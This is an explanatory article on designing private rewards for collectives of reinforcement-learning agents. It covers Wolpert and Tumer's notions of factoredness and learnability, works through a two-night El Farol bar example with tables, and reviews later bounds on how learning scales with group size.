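# Factoredness and learnability in designing rewards for collectives of learning agents

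## One objective and many learners

Reward design for collectives is the problem of choosing a reward for each member of a group to learn from, when the members learn separately and a single objective measures the performance of the whole group. It comes up in data networks, fleets of vehicles and power grids, where many programs act at once and nobody can direct them all from one place. Firms face a similar problem when a sales department and a factory work to their own targets while the owners care about the company's overall result. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center developed a general approach from 1999 onwards. They require that whatever raises a member's reward also raises the group's objective, and they call such a reward *factored*. The member should also be able to see the effect of its own actions in the reward, and the reward's *learnability* is how well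 it can do so.

### Agents, rewards and the global objective

In the systems Wolpert and Tumer had in mind, each member of the group is a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that acts, receives a number as its reward, and changes its behaviour to earn higher rewards later. It learns only from the actions it has tried and the rewards they earned, so it must sometimes try an action that looks poor, in case it turns out to be better.

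*General Principles of Learning-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) uses a simple learning agent that chooses one of seven nights each week to visit a bar. The agent keeps an estimate of the reward for each night and chooses at random, with higher odds for nights with higher estimates. At the end of the week it receives its reward, moves its estimate for the night it attended part of the way towards that reward, and leaves the other six unchanged. A temperature parameter sets how strongly the odds favour nights with higher estimates. The temperature falls over the weeks, so the agent explores less later on.

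This agent has no model of the other agents. Tumer and Wolpert's *A Survey of Collectives* calls such learners "solipsistic". The other agents' actions are simply part of the environment that produces the reward. Agents could instead be built to model each other, but then each agent's model of another must include the other's model of it, and this regress has no natural end.

A *collective* is a group of learning agents together with a single function, the *global objective* or G, that rates their joint behaviour. Wolpert and Tumer call this function the world utility. G might be the total throughput of a data network, the value of the scientific data that a team of planetary rovers gathers, or the market value of a company. Each agent learns from its own signal, called its *private reward*, or private utility in Wolpert and Tumer's terms. The designer cares only about G, but each agent responds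 only to its private reward, so the design problem is to find private rewards that will produce a high G if the agents do well on them.

A large part of the difficulty is *credit assignment*, working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* illustrates it with two agents, one that does something useful and one that acts unhelpfully. If both then receive the same reward, it is impossible to tell from the reward which of them earned it.

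### What the NASA work was for

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, coined the name COIN (from "COllective INtelligence") for large systems of this sort and listed the circumstances in which a central controller fails. Some parts may be unable to communicate with a centre, the centre may lack the computing power to decide for everybody, or nobody may know what algorithm it should run even if it has enough power. Their examples include communication satellite constellations, routing over a power grid, air traffic and the control of a large chemical plant.

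Engineers conventionally build such a system by modelling its dynamics in detail and then tuning the interactions between its parts by hand. Wolpert and Tumer objected that this is laborious, often produces fragile systems, and yields techniques that rarely transfer to other problems. Learning agents can work without an accurate model, which may be unattainable anyway because a large system is noisy and partly broken most of the time and its surroundings change.

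A single learning agent in charge of everything would not work either, because it would have too many options to search. If 168 agents each choose one of seven nights, there are roughly 10<sup>142</sup> joint choices. With 168 separate learners, each has only seven options to compare, but someone must decide how to reward each learner. Wolpert and Tumer centred their research programme, which ran until about 2004, on this question.

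Neighbouring fields had touched on it without quite asking it. Game theory mostly studies what rational players will do in a game that already exists, whereas the designer of a collective has to work backwards from the desired behaviour to the game. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that writes rules for auctions and the like, does work backwards, but it deals with people, who arrive with preferences of their own. Wolpert and Tumer compare the economist's position with that of an antitrust regulator, who can only put penalties on top of what companies already want. The engineer of a collective has the entire "psychology" of the agents to play with. (Anyone who sets pay in a firm is closer to the regulator.)

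### A bar with two nights

The standard test case is the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. People decide independently whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only when it is not too full. Any forecast they all share will be wrong, because they will all go if they expect a quiet evening and all stay home if they expect a crowd.

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, turned this into a design problem with a definite G. Each agent attends on one of seven nights, and a night with x visitors has the value α·x·exp(−x/c), where α is a weight that makes some nights count for more than others. The value peaks at c visitors, because the evening is dull with fewer and the room is crowded with more. G for a week is the sum of the seven nights' values.

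With c = 6, 168 agents are four times as many as it would take to fill every night to its best size, so the best arrangement is lopsided. When all nights carry equal weight, six of them should have six visitors each, and the remaining 132 agents should all attend the seventh. The seventh night is then worth almost nothing, but the other six stay at their best size.

In a version small enough to work out by hand, twenty agents each choose one of two nights, both with weight 1, and c is 3. Wolpert and Tumer's *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* uses the same c with sixty agents and seven nights. A night with x visitors is worth x·exp(−x/3), and G is the sum of the two nights' values. If the visitors on a night divide its value equally, each gets exp(−x/3).

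| Agents on the quieter and the busier night | G | Equal share, quieter night | Equal share, busier night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 20 | 0.03 | no visitors | 0.001 |
| 1 and 19 | 0.75 | 0.717 | 0.002 |
| 3 and 17 | 1.16 | 0.368 | 0.003 |
| 4 and 16 | 1.13 | 0.264 | 0.005 |
| 6 and 14 | 0.94 | 0.135 | 0.009 |
| 8 and 12 | 0.78 | 0.069 | 0.018 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.71 | 0.036 | 0.036 |

The best split is 3 agents on one night and 17 on the other, which gives a G of about 1.16. The even split gives only 0.71, and of the 21 possible splits, only the two that leave a night empty do worse. Agents that chose a night by coin toss each week would average about 0.79. Learning could therefore raise G substantially, provided the agents learn from the right signal.

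### Two obvious rewards

The first candidate is the *team reward*, which gives every agent G itself. Tumer and Wolpert describe this as the traditional approach when reinforcement learning is used with many agents. Its appeal is that no agent can do well at the group's expense, because each agent's only reward is the group's result.

When every agent is rewarded with G, each one's reward also depends on what the others do. Suppose that one agent in the two-night bar is choosing a night, and that nine of the other nineteen agents attend one night and ten attend the other. The agent's own choice changes G by about 0.016. But while the agents still choose more or less at random, G varies from week to week with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the agent switches nights and G rises by 0.1, the switch probably had little to do with it, yet the agent will raise its estimate for the new night.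 An agent that made a harmful choice that week will also raise its estimate for that choice. These errors average out with enough repetitions, and the delay may be tolerable in a group of twenty, but each agent's share of the total variation shrinks as the group grows.

Bagnell and Ng (2005) later proved, in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, that in the worst case, algorithms that learn from a global reward alone need a number of examples that grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. For algorithms that also use local reward signals, they could guarantee good performance with a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. Some problems may need fewer examples than the worst case, but the bound rules out a method that avoids this proportional growth on every problem using only the team reward.

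The team reward also requires someone to observe the whole system, compute G and broadcast it to every agent, and many of the systems Wolpert and Tumer cared about have little capacity for that.

The alternative is a *local reward*, which depends only on what happens in the agent's own part of the system. In the bar this is an equal share of the reward for the agent's own night, exp(−x/3) in the small version. Wolpert and colleagues call it uniform division and treat it as the natural, if naive, choice. An agent needs to know only how many visitors came on its own night. Its choice of night also has a clear effect on its reward. The share is 0.036 on one night and 0.026 on the other, whereas the team reward changed by 2 per cent, from 0.71 to 0.73. The shares add up to G, so it looks as if agents that each pursue a larger share must raise G.

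They do the opposite. In the best split, three agents attend on the quiet night and seventeen on the busy one, and each of the seventeen gets 0.003. An agent that moves to the quiet night gets 0.264, but G drops from 1.16 to 1.13, because the three others together lose more than the newcomer gains. More agents have the same reason to move until the split is ten and ten, where each gets 0.036 and would get 0.026 by moving. Agents that learn this reward perfectly therefore end up with a G of 0.71, which is below what they would average by tossing coins. Wolpert and colleagues saw the same thing in their seven-night version and describe it as a tragedy of the commons, in which each party's pursuit of its own gain depletes what they all share.

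### Two demands in conflict

The team reward steers every agent toward the global objective, but an agent can barely detect its own effect on that reward. The local reward makes the agent's effect clear but steers it in the wrong direction. In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) state informally that private rewards should be both "aligned" with the global objective and "learnable", meaning that agents can readily see how their behaviour affects what they receive.

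Tumer and Wolpert write of factoredness and learnability, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, that "typically these two desiderata conflict with one another". Their reason is that a reward can keep an agent from working against the others only if it takes account of what they are doing. The reward then depends in a complicated way on many agents' choices, which makes it hard for one agent to learn from. In the bar example, an agent that moves to the quiet night lowers the value of the evening for the people already there, but its own share does not include their loss. Any reward that did include it would have to depend on more than the agent's own enjoyment.

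Alignment and learnability typically conflict, but not always, and much of Wolpert and Tumer's work looks for ways to improve one without losing the other. Their main device, the difference reward, subtracts from the global objective G a term that the agent's own action cannot influence. This removes some of the noise from the agent's reward while keeping it aligned with G. They did not claim that it removes all the noise.

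Researchers with no connection to the NASA group run into the same conflict. Le and Ta (2026), in *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs*, call it the "reward dilemma" of multi-agent reinforcement learning. They ran one standard algorithm on two scenarios of a simulated foraging game, once with a shared reward and once with separate rewards. The shared reward led to convergence in both scenarios, but learning was noisier when there were many agents. Separate rewards could lead to faster convergence in large groups, but the agents could settle on poor behaviour where the task required cooperation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) addresses the problem for teams of language-model agents, in which a planner hands work to several workers. Its training signal combines a shared reward for the accuracy of the final answer, a separate estimate of each agent's contribution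 to that answer, and a component for how well the agents use their tools.

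## Checking that a reward is aligned with the global objective

Before any agent has learned anything, a designer can check whether a private reward is aligned with G by comparing how the reward and G each rank the actions available to one agent.

### Intelligence as a rank

Wolpert and Tumer measure how well an agent does with a quantity that does not depend on the units of its reward. They call it *intelligence*, though it has little to do with the everyday meaning of the word. An agent's intelligence is the share of its possible actions, including the one it took, that would have scored no better than the one it took if the other agents' actions had stayed the same. An agent that made the best choice available, given what the others did, has an intelligence of 1. In an example from Tumer and Agogino, 60 per cent of an agent's possible moves would have given it a worse result, so its intelligence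 is 0.6.

Doubling every reward does not change what the agent should do or the agent's rank. An agent also does not lose rank for missing a reward that the other agents' choices had already put out of reach. The rank does not distinguish skill from luck. Wolpert and Tumer intended this because they wanted to judge behaviour without looking inside the agent.

An agent's intelligence can be measured against any function that scores the group's behaviour, so the same action can rank high on the private reward and low on G, or the reverse. In the best arrangement of the seven-night bar, six nights have six agents each and everyone else attends the seventh. The agents on the crowded night share a value close to zero equally, and any one of them would have received 0.31 on another night, so its intelligence measured by the local reward is one seventh, the lowest possible. Its intelligence measured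 by G is 1, because a seventh visitor would lower the value of any other night from 2.21 to 2.18 and the crowded night would gain next to nothing from the departure.

### The definition

Wolpert (2003), in *Theory of Collective Intelligence*, defines a private reward as *factored* when the agent's intelligence measured by that reward equals its intelligence measured by G, in every state the group could be in. A state here is a full list of what all the agents are doing. Wolpert then proves that this is the same as a simpler condition. Writing g<sub>i</sub> for agent i's reward, the condition is

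sign[g<sub>i</sub>(z) − g<sub>i</sub>(z′)] = sign[G(z) − G(z′)]

for every pair of states z and z′ that differ only in agent i's action. The reward must go up when G goes up, go down when G goes down, and stay the same when G stays the same. The two versions are equivalent because a rank depends only on order. If two functions put the agent's actions in the same order, each action has the same percentile under both, and if the percentiles match for every action, so does the order.

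A second theorem states that a reward is factored exactly when it is a strictly increasing function of G, where the function may differ for each combination of the other agents' actions. The team reward is the simplest case. The designer may also multiply G by a positive number or, as in the difference reward, subtract an amount that only the other agents determine. An agent's intelligence, measured by G, would also be a factored reward, since it ranks the agent's actions exactly as G does.

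Wolpert and colleagues also considered another reasonable-sounding requirement, that any change which raises every agent's reward must also raise G. Rewards that add up to G, such as the equal shares in the bar, always meet it. But most changes benefit some agents and harm others, and the requirement doesn't restrict those, so a group can meet it and still fall quickly to the lowest value of G.

### The two-night bar

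We can run the sign test on the small bar from the previous section (twenty agents, two nights, c = 3) by fixing nineteen agents' choices and varying the remaining agent's choice. The table gives that agent's equal share and G for each choice.

| Others already on the quieter night | Share if it joins them | Share if it joins the busier night | G if it joins the quieter night | G if it joins the busier night | Do share and G point the same way? |
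|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.717 | 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.03 | yes |
| 2 | 0.368 | 0.002 | 1.16 | 1.07 | yes |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.003 | 1.13 | 1.16 | no |
| 6 | 0.097 | 0.009 | 0.85 | 0.94 | no |
| 9 | 0.036 | 0.026 | 0.71 | 0.73 | no |

An agent's share is always larger on the quieter night, but choosing that night gives a higher G only if at most two other agents have chosen it. In all other cases, the local reward fails the test.

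At the best split, each of the seventeen agents on the busy night faces the choice shown in the row with three others on the quieter night. An agent that moves gains 0.260. The three agents already on the quieter night lose 0.104 each, or 0.313 together, and the sixteen still on the busy night gain 0.022 between them. These changes add up to a fall of 0.031 in G, but the mover's reward includes none of the 0.313 loss.

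At 10 and 10 the same reward keeps everyone in place, although a move by any one of the twenty agents would raise G.

### Degrees of factoredness

By the definition a reward either passes or fails, and a reward that fails on one pair of states in a million counts as unfactored. Wolpert remarked that "Factoredness is simply a bit" and sketched some graded measures. One of them is the probability that a random change in one agent's action moves the reward and G in the same direction. Agogino and Tumer (2005), in *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains*, turned the idea into a formula for the *degree of factoredness* of a reward at a state z:

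F<sub>i</sub>(z) = Σ<sub>z′</sub> u[(g<sub>i</sub>(z) − g<sub>i</sub>(z′)) · (G(z) − G(z′))] ÷ Σ<sub>z′</sub> 1

The sums run over the states z′ that differ from z only in agent i's part. The function u equals 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Its argument is positive when the reward and G both rise or both fall, so F is the fraction of the agent's alternatives that change both in the same direction. If either is unchanged, the product is zero and the alternative counts as a failure. The team reward therefore gets the score of 1 that Agogino and Tumer assign to it only in states where every one of the agent's alternatives would change G.

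In the two-night bar, each agent has only one alternative, so F is either 0 or 1 at each state. At the best split, it is 1 for the three agents on the quiet night and 0 for the other seventeen. Averaged over every combination of choices, F for the local reward is only about 0.0007, because most combinations are close to an even split, where the local reward and G move in opposite directions.

The formula requires evaluating G in states that did not occur, usually with a simulator, but it does not require any learning. Agogino and Tumer applied it to thirty simulated planetary rovers that observe points of interest. G counts only the closest observation of each point, whereas a rover's local reward counts all its own observations, including those of points that another rover observes more closely. They let the rovers move at random, recorded the resulting states, sampled alternatives to each,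 and mapped F over the rovers' sensor readings. In part of the map, the local reward changed in the same direction as G less often than a random reward would have. A later version of the work, *Analyzing and Visualizing Multiagent Rewards in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (Agogino and Tumer, 2008), reports that in its harder test, choosing a reward from such maps, which also show learnability, was about a hundred times faster than running full simulations.

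A single average over random states can mislead, however. If we reverse the sign of the local reward in the bar, an agent does best in the larger crowd. This reward moves with G in more than 99.9 per cent of one-agent changes. From an even split, agents that learn it will raise G until they reach the best split, 3 and 17. But the last three agents also do better by joining the crowd, so all twenty end up on one night and G falls to 0.03, its lowest possible value. The rare failures are all in the states that the agents reach by learning. Agogino and Tumer noted that the choice of states might matter and that one could record states during learning instead. Their preliminary comparison for the rovers showed little difference, but the bar example shows that this need not carry over to other problems. F also gives the same weight to a change that barely lowers G and one that ruins it.

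### What alignment guarantees at equilibrium

A *Nash equilibrium* is a state in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own action, so every agent has intelligence 1 for its private reward. If the rewards are factored, every agent then also has intelligence 1 for G. The converse holds too, and Wolpert concludes that the equilibria of factored rewards are exactly the states where no agent can raise G by changing only its own action. In the two-night bar, agents with factored rewards can settle only at the best splits, 3 and 17 or 17 and 3, and not at 10 and 10.

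When rewards are factored, a group with finitely many joint actions always has an equilibrium in which each agent plays a definite action. At the joint action with the highest G, no agent can raise G by changing its own action, so none can raise its own reward either. Many other games have no such equilibrium. In matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, the loser always wants to switch.

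Game theorists call this structure a *potential game*. In such a game, a single function of everyone's actions, the potential, rises or falls with a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its action. In an exact potential game the two change by the same amount, and Wolpert cites the team reward as the standard example. In an ordinal potential game only the direction of change has to match, which is the same condition as the sign test. A factored collective is an ordinal potential game whose potential is G.

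A reward can have a potential without being aligned with the global objective, as the local reward in the bar shows. Its potential is the sum, over all nights, of the share each visitor would receive if there were one visitor, two visitors, and so on up to the actual attendance. When one agent changes nights, this total changes by exactly as much as that agent's own share. The total is 4.12 at the best split, 4.38 at 4 and 16, and 4.88 at 10 and 10, where it peaks. The agents therefore climb steadily towards the maximum of this total, which is not the maximum of the global objective.

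Factored rewards also guide agents toward higher G before they reach an equilibrium. An agent with high intelligence has few alternatives that would improve its reward, and so few that would improve G. Wolpert infers that if all the agents have high intelligence, the group is close to a local maximum of G. Closeness here is measured by rank, so an agent that takes the second best of a thousand actions has an intelligence of 0.999 however much better the best one is. Factoredness ensures that a move that improves an agent's reward also raises G, but Wolpert adds that the move may still harm the rewards of other agents.

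### Poor equilibria

An equilibrium of factored rewards may be far below the best that the group could do. If one of the two nights in the bar counts double, x visitors give that night a value of 2x·exp(−x/3). The best arrangement has three agents on the double night and seventeen on the ordinary one, with a G of 2.27. Putting seventeen agents on the double night and three on the ordinary one gives a G of only 1.22, but this is also an equilibrium of every factored reward. One agent leaving the double night would lower G to 1.21, and one joining it would lower G to 1.12. At least nine agents would have to leave the double night together to raise G above 1.22.

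Which equilibrium the group reaches depends on where it starts. If agents move one at a time, and only when the move raises G, the group reaches the good arrangement when it starts with eleven or fewer agents on the double night, and the poor one when it starts with thirteen or more. From twelve it can reach either. If each agent chooses its first night by tossing a coin, thirteen or more will start on the double night about 13 per cent of the time, and exactly twelve about 12 per cent of the time.

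The *price of anarchy* measures how bad such outcomes can be. For an objective that the group wants to maximise, it is the best possible value divided by the value at the worst equilibrium. In this lopsided bar, factored rewards give a price of 2.27 divided by 1.22, or about 1.9. Under the local reward, the agents settle with eleven on the double night and nine on the other, which gives a G of 1.01 and a price of 2.2. Alignment helps here, but factoredness alone does not bound the price, so any bound has to come from the shape of G. Suppose two agents produce a G of 100 by meeting at one place, 1 by meeting at another and 0 by missing each other. Meeting at the worse place is then an equilibrium of the team reward, with a price of 100.

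A better private reward cannot remove these poor equilibria as long as it stays factored, because all factored rewards have the same equilibria. Wolpert therefore treats the risk of getting stuck in one as a separate term in his central equation for a collective's performance. Tumer and Agogino handle this risk with search methods such as simulated annealing, which occasionally accepts a worse state to escape a local maximum. They report that combining such a method with well-designed rewards beat simulated annealing alone by a factor of more than a hundred.

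### When several agents move at once

The sign test compares states that differ in one agent's action, whereas learning agents all adjust at the same time. Wolpert and colleagues state that their definition does not cover changes by several agents at once.

In the bar with equal nights, any agent at the even split would raise G by moving, but if all ten agents on one night moved together, G would fall from 0.71 to 0.03. Up to nine could move together and still leave G higher than before. Near the best split, fewer simultaneous moves are enough to lower G. With 2 agents on one night and 18 on the other, G is 1.07, and any one of the eighteen could raise it to 1.16 by switching. If three of them switch in the same week, G drops to 1.05, and if all eighteen do, it drops to 0.03. A factored reward gives each of the eighteen the same reason to switch and doesn't determine which one should.

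*Disentangling Successor Features for Coordination in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies factoredness to the value functions that learning agents estimate, and claims that high factoredness ensures "globally beneficial updates in decentralized training". That holds for one agent's update if the other agents do not change, but in decentralised training they usually change too.

Designers can reduce the problem by changing when the agents learn. In one experiment, Tumer and Wolpert had 100 agents choose randomly at first, then switched them to learning four at a time, so that no agent faced a sudden change in the behaviour of all the others. They noted that the group's performance might still get worse before it settled down.

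## Checking that an agent can learn from a reward

A factored reward raises G only if the agents find the actions that earn more of that reward. Learnability measures how easily they can find those actions. Wolpert and Tumer published one formula for it in 1999 and another in 2003.

### The 1999 ratio

Wolpert and colleagues compared two sensitivities: how much a reward changes when the agent's own action changes slightly, and how much it changes when everyone else's actions do. At a state z, the learnability of agent i's reward is

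λ<sub>i</sub>(z) = ‖∇<sub>i</sub> g<sub>i</sub>(z)‖ ÷ ‖∇<sub>−i</sub> g<sub>i</sub>(z)‖

The numerator is the length of the reward's gradient with respect to agent i's own action, and the denominator is the length of its gradient with respect to all the other agents' actions. Wolpert and Tumer later called this ratio *differential learnability* and treated it as a linear approximation that holds near one state.

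Suppose a reward is the sum of N agents' contributions. Its slope with respect to each contribution is 1. For any one agent, the slopes for the other agents form a vector of N − 1 ones, which has length √(N − 1). Dividing the agent's own slope by this length gives a learnability of 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.23 for 20 agents and 0.045 for 500.

The team reward G in the two-night bar gives the same figures. We can write an agent's choice as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) or (0, 1), and allow fractions in between. G depends only on the two attendance totals, and every agent's choice enters those totals in the same way, so the ratio for 20 agents is again 0.23 wherever G has a nonzero slope. The local reward's ratio depends on attendance. With five agents on one night and fifteen on the other, it is 0.46 for an agent on the quieter night and about 19 for an agent on the busier one, where the share is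 already so small that one more visitor hardly changes it.

A weakness of the ratio is that it measures how much the other agents could change the reward but doesn't account for how much their choices actually vary. If the other nineteen agents never changed their choices, they would add no noise, but the team reward's ratio would still be 0.23.

### The 2003 formula

The later version replaces slopes with averages and variances. For two of the agent's actions, a and b, Tumer and Wolpert define learnability as

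Λ<sub>i</sub>(a, b) = √( [E(g<sub>i</sub>; a) − E(g<sub>i</sub>; b)]² ÷ Σ<sub>c</sub> f(c) · Var(g<sub>i</sub>; c) )

E(g<sub>i</sub>; a) is the expected reward from action a, and Var(g<sub>i</sub>; c) is the variance of the reward from action c. Each of the agent's possible actions c has weight f(c) in the average variance. Learnability is therefore the gap between the two expected rewards, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Multiplying the reward by a constant, or adding one to it, doesn't change learnability. Wolpert points out that the quantity is familiar from Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method for finding the measurement that best separates two groups.

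The averages and variances are taken over the agent's *training set*, its record of past actions and the rewards that followed. The agent does not observe the other agents directly, so this record is its only evidence about them. If the record shows exactly what the others are doing, the variance is zero and even the team reward is easy to learn from. If many behaviours of the others fit the record equally well, the variance is large.

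Wolpert's full theory replaces the training set with a *worldview*, which contains everything the agent uses to choose its action, including prior assumptions and outside instructions. Changing the reward changes both what the worldview contains and how clearly a given worldview separates one action from another. Wolpert analyses the second effect and assumes that a reward which separates the actions better for a given worldview would also have produced a more informative worldview.

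Tumer and Wolpert state that if one reward is more learnable than another for every pair of actions, then, once scaled appropriately, it gives the agent a higher expected intelligence. The scaling matters because the agent's temperature, which controls how often it explores, is in the same units as the reward. The proof also assumes that switching rewards only shifts and stretches the distributions of reward, without changing their shapes. It further assumes that the agent does at least as well, on average, when the reward distributions for different actions, based on its record, overlap less. Wolpert notes that no rule of this kind can hold for every learning algorithm, and he chose the most cautious one he could find.

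A better learning algorithm does not remove the problem of a reward with low learnability. Wolpert observes that under such a reward, even an agent that draws the best possible conclusions from its record can have an intelligence far below 1, because the record contains too little information about what the other agents will do.

### The central equation

Wolpert's *central equation* shows how learnability, alignment and the shape of G combine to determine how well a collective performs. Let s stand for everything the designer can set, such as the private rewards. N<sub>g</sub> is the list of all the agents' intelligences measured by their private rewards, and N<sub>G</sub> is the same list measured by G. Then

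P(G | s) = ∫ dN<sub>G</sub> P(G | N<sub>G</sub>, s) ∫ dN<sub>g</sub> P(N<sub>G</sub> | N<sub>g</sub>, s) P(N<sub>g</sub> | s)

The equation follows from the ordinary rules of probability and assumes nothing about the agents. The integrals add up the probabilities over every possible pair of lists. It is easiest to read from the right:

- P(N<sub>g</sub> | s) is the probability that the agents do well by their own rewards. Learnable rewards put most of this probability on lists close to 1.
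- P(N<sub>G</sub> | N<sub>g</sub>, s) is the probability that agents who do well by their own rewards also do well by G. With factored rewards the two lists are identical.
- P(G | N<sub>G</sub>, s) is the probability of a good G when every agent is doing well by G. It is high if the local maxima of G are nearly as good as the best one, and low if the group is likely to get stuck at a poor equilibrium.

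Wolpert associates these factors with machine learning, economics and search respectively. The team reward is perfectly factored, but its learnability falls as the group grows.

In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari compared methods that take different factors into account. Twenty agents each put one item into a bin of capacity 12, aiming to use as few bins as possible. The search used simulated annealing, and the learnable, factored reward was a difference reward. The average results after 200 steps were as follows.

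| Method | Factors it addresses | Bins in use |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward with annealing | learnability, alignment, search | 3.32 |
| Difference reward alone | learnability, alignment | 3.52 |
| Annealing alone | search | 6.00 |
| Team reward with annealing | alignment, search | 7.84 |
| Team reward alone | alignment | 7.84 |

Attending to more factors did not always help. Adding annealing to the team reward made no difference, and the combination did worse than annealing alone. Wolpert and colleagues attribute this gap to having tuned annealing more carefully when it was used alone. The larger improvement came from replacing the team reward with one that was equally aligned and easier to learn from.

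### Signal and noise in the two-night bar

The 2003 formula is simple enough to apply by hand to the two-night bar. Suppose one agent compares the two nights while each of the other nineteen independently picks the first night with probability 0.25 every week. On average, 4.75 of them attend the first night, already more than the best number, three. G is therefore higher, on average, if the agent chooses the second night.

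The expected team reward G is 1.013 if the agent chooses the second night and 0.965 if it chooses the first. The difference of 0.048 correctly favors the second night, but the other nineteen agents' choices make G vary with a standard deviation of about 0.142. The learnability of G is 0.048 divided by 0.142, or about 0.34.

The local reward gives an expected share of 0.177 on the first night and 0.008 on the second. The gap is 0.170 and the standard deviation, averaged over the two nights, is 0.078, so the learnability is 2.2. That is more than six times the team reward's learnability, but the local reward favours the first night, which is the worse choice for G.

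When G is the sum of the values of 25 independent copies of the bar, the agent's own effect on G is still 0.048, but the 24 other bars add their own variation and the standard deviation rises to 0.726. The team reward's learnability falls to 0.066. The local reward depends only on attendance in the agent's own bar, so its learnability stays at 2.2.

These ratios determine how many trials an agent needs. If an agent tries each night n times and compares the average rewards, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of √(2/n) times that of a single reward. For the averages to be in the right order 95 per cent of the time, the gap between the expected rewards must be about 1.645 times this standard deviation, which requires n to be about 5.4/Λ².

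| Reward | Expected on the first night | Expected on the second night | Learnability | Visits to each night needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward, one bar | 0.965 | 1.013 | 0.34 | 47 |
| Team reward, 25 bars | 24.991 | 25.039 | 0.066 | 1,230 |
| Local reward, one bar or 25 | 0.177 | 0.008 | 2.2 | 1 |

With the local reward, the first night has the higher reward about 999 times in 1,000 after a single visit to each night. The agent therefore learns almost immediately to prefer the first night, and choosing it lowers G.

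An agent would take almost 2,500 weeks to make the 1,230 visits to each night that it needs to learn from the team reward, and the calculation assumes that the other agents keep choosing in the same way, which they won't because they are learning too. To cope with this, the agents in several of the NASA experiments gave old rewards less weight than recent ones, but that limits how much evidence an agent can accumulate. If an agent discounts its earlier rewards for a night by 4 per cent at each new visit, it never has more than the equivalent of 49 visits to draw on, which is just enough to learn from the team reward with one bar. With 25 bars, the discount would have to be below 0.2 per cent per visit, and the agent would then be slow to notice any change in the others.

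### How the number of trials grows

In the example, 25 times as many agents needed about 26 times as many trials. This fits Bagnell and Ng's worst-case bound for the team reward, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Their proof uses a problem in which each of n agents chooses once between two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and the global reward is the fraction of agents that chose correctly.

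The proof counts outcomes. One trial can return only n + 1 different values of the global reward, so m trials can return at most (n + 1)<sup>m</sup> different sequences. A learning algorithm without any randomness of its own can therefore finish with at most that many different answers. If the correct actions are set by coin toss, the chance that any one fixed answer is nearly right shrinks exponentially with n. With too few trials, the algorithm has too few possible answers for one of them to be nearly right in most cases. For a result within 0.05 of the best, the number of trials must be at least

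m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) ÷ ln(n + 1)

and the conclusion also covers algorithms that use randomness.

For 500 agents the bound is 26 trials. Bagnell and Ng illustrate their result with a city of 100,000 traffic lights that gets one trial a day, and suggest that learning might take on the order of 100,000 days. The formula gives a lower bound of only about 2,800 days, because of its logarithm and constant. But this bound applies even to a single algorithm that chooses and remembers every agent's action. Separate learners need more trials. If all the agents in this problem choose at random and each compares its own averages, the team reward has a learnability of 2/√(n − 1), and each agent needs about 1.35 × (n − 1) tries of each action, or roughly 675 in a group of 500.

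In Bagnell and Ng's positive result, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of n. The agents in the bar each pursue their own local reward, whereas Bagnell and Ng's method uses the local rewards as data to estimate how every part of the system works. It then computes the joint behaviour that is best for the total, so the agents do not work against each other. The growth is logarithmic because all n parts can be estimated from the same trials, and adding parts only slightly raises the chance that one of the estimates is badly off.

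The method requires the global reward to be the average of the local ones, and each agent's state to directly influence only a limited number of known neighbours. The agents must explore every local situation often enough. Someone must also collect the estimates and solve the resulting model, which Bagnell and Ng acknowledge is a heavy computation.

Bagnell and Ng also tested the simpler approach, in which each agent learns only from rewards in its neighbourhood, on a simulated ring of computers. A computer is more likely to fail when its neighbour has failed, and the agents decide which computers to reboot. With local rewards, the agents needed about the same number of examples at every size tested, up to more than 100 agents, whereas with the global reward the number grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. The local version is not guaranteed to reach the best cooperative behaviour,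 as Bagnell and Ng point out, and it does not reach it in the two-night bar.

### Recent bounds

Recent work mostly studies *policy gradient* methods, in which each agent repeatedly adjusts its behaviour in the direction that its recent rewards suggest will pay more. The variance of that estimated direction plays the same role as the variance in the 2003 formula. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, write it, for one agent under a shared reward, as approximately

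σ²<sub>self</sub> + (N − 1) σ²<sub>others</sub>

where σ²<sub>self</sub> comes from the agent's own exploration and σ²<sub>others</sub> from each of the other agents. They measured the variance in a game in which N agents each place one unit of demand on one of N resources. It rose from 8.9 with 5 agents to about 5,700 with 1,500 agents.

Yang and Liu avoid much of this noise with a reference model, an engineering calculation of what an efficient system would look like. Each agent receives a second signal that shows whether its action moved the system towards that reference, and the variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents upwards. They prove that the number of training steps needed can be independent of the number of agents if the reference always points towards better performance, but many problems have no such reference. The best weight on the second signal approaches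 1 as the group grows, so a very large group learns almost entirely from the reference rather than from G. With the fixed weight of 0.9 that they used for groups of 100 or more, one hundredth of the shared reward's variance remains, and that part still grows with N.

*COSAC* (2026) studies teams whose agents act one after another. It finds that the variance of a shared training signal grows in proportion to the number of agents, and that the variance can grow exponentially under one alternative, which corrects each agent's signal for the updates of the agents before it. Its own method estimates each agent's contribution by fitting the team reward as a sum of individual parts. When the agents' actions interact, the true reward is not such a sum, which biases the credit each agent receives. The method reduces noise, but the agents' signals may be less aligned with the team reward.

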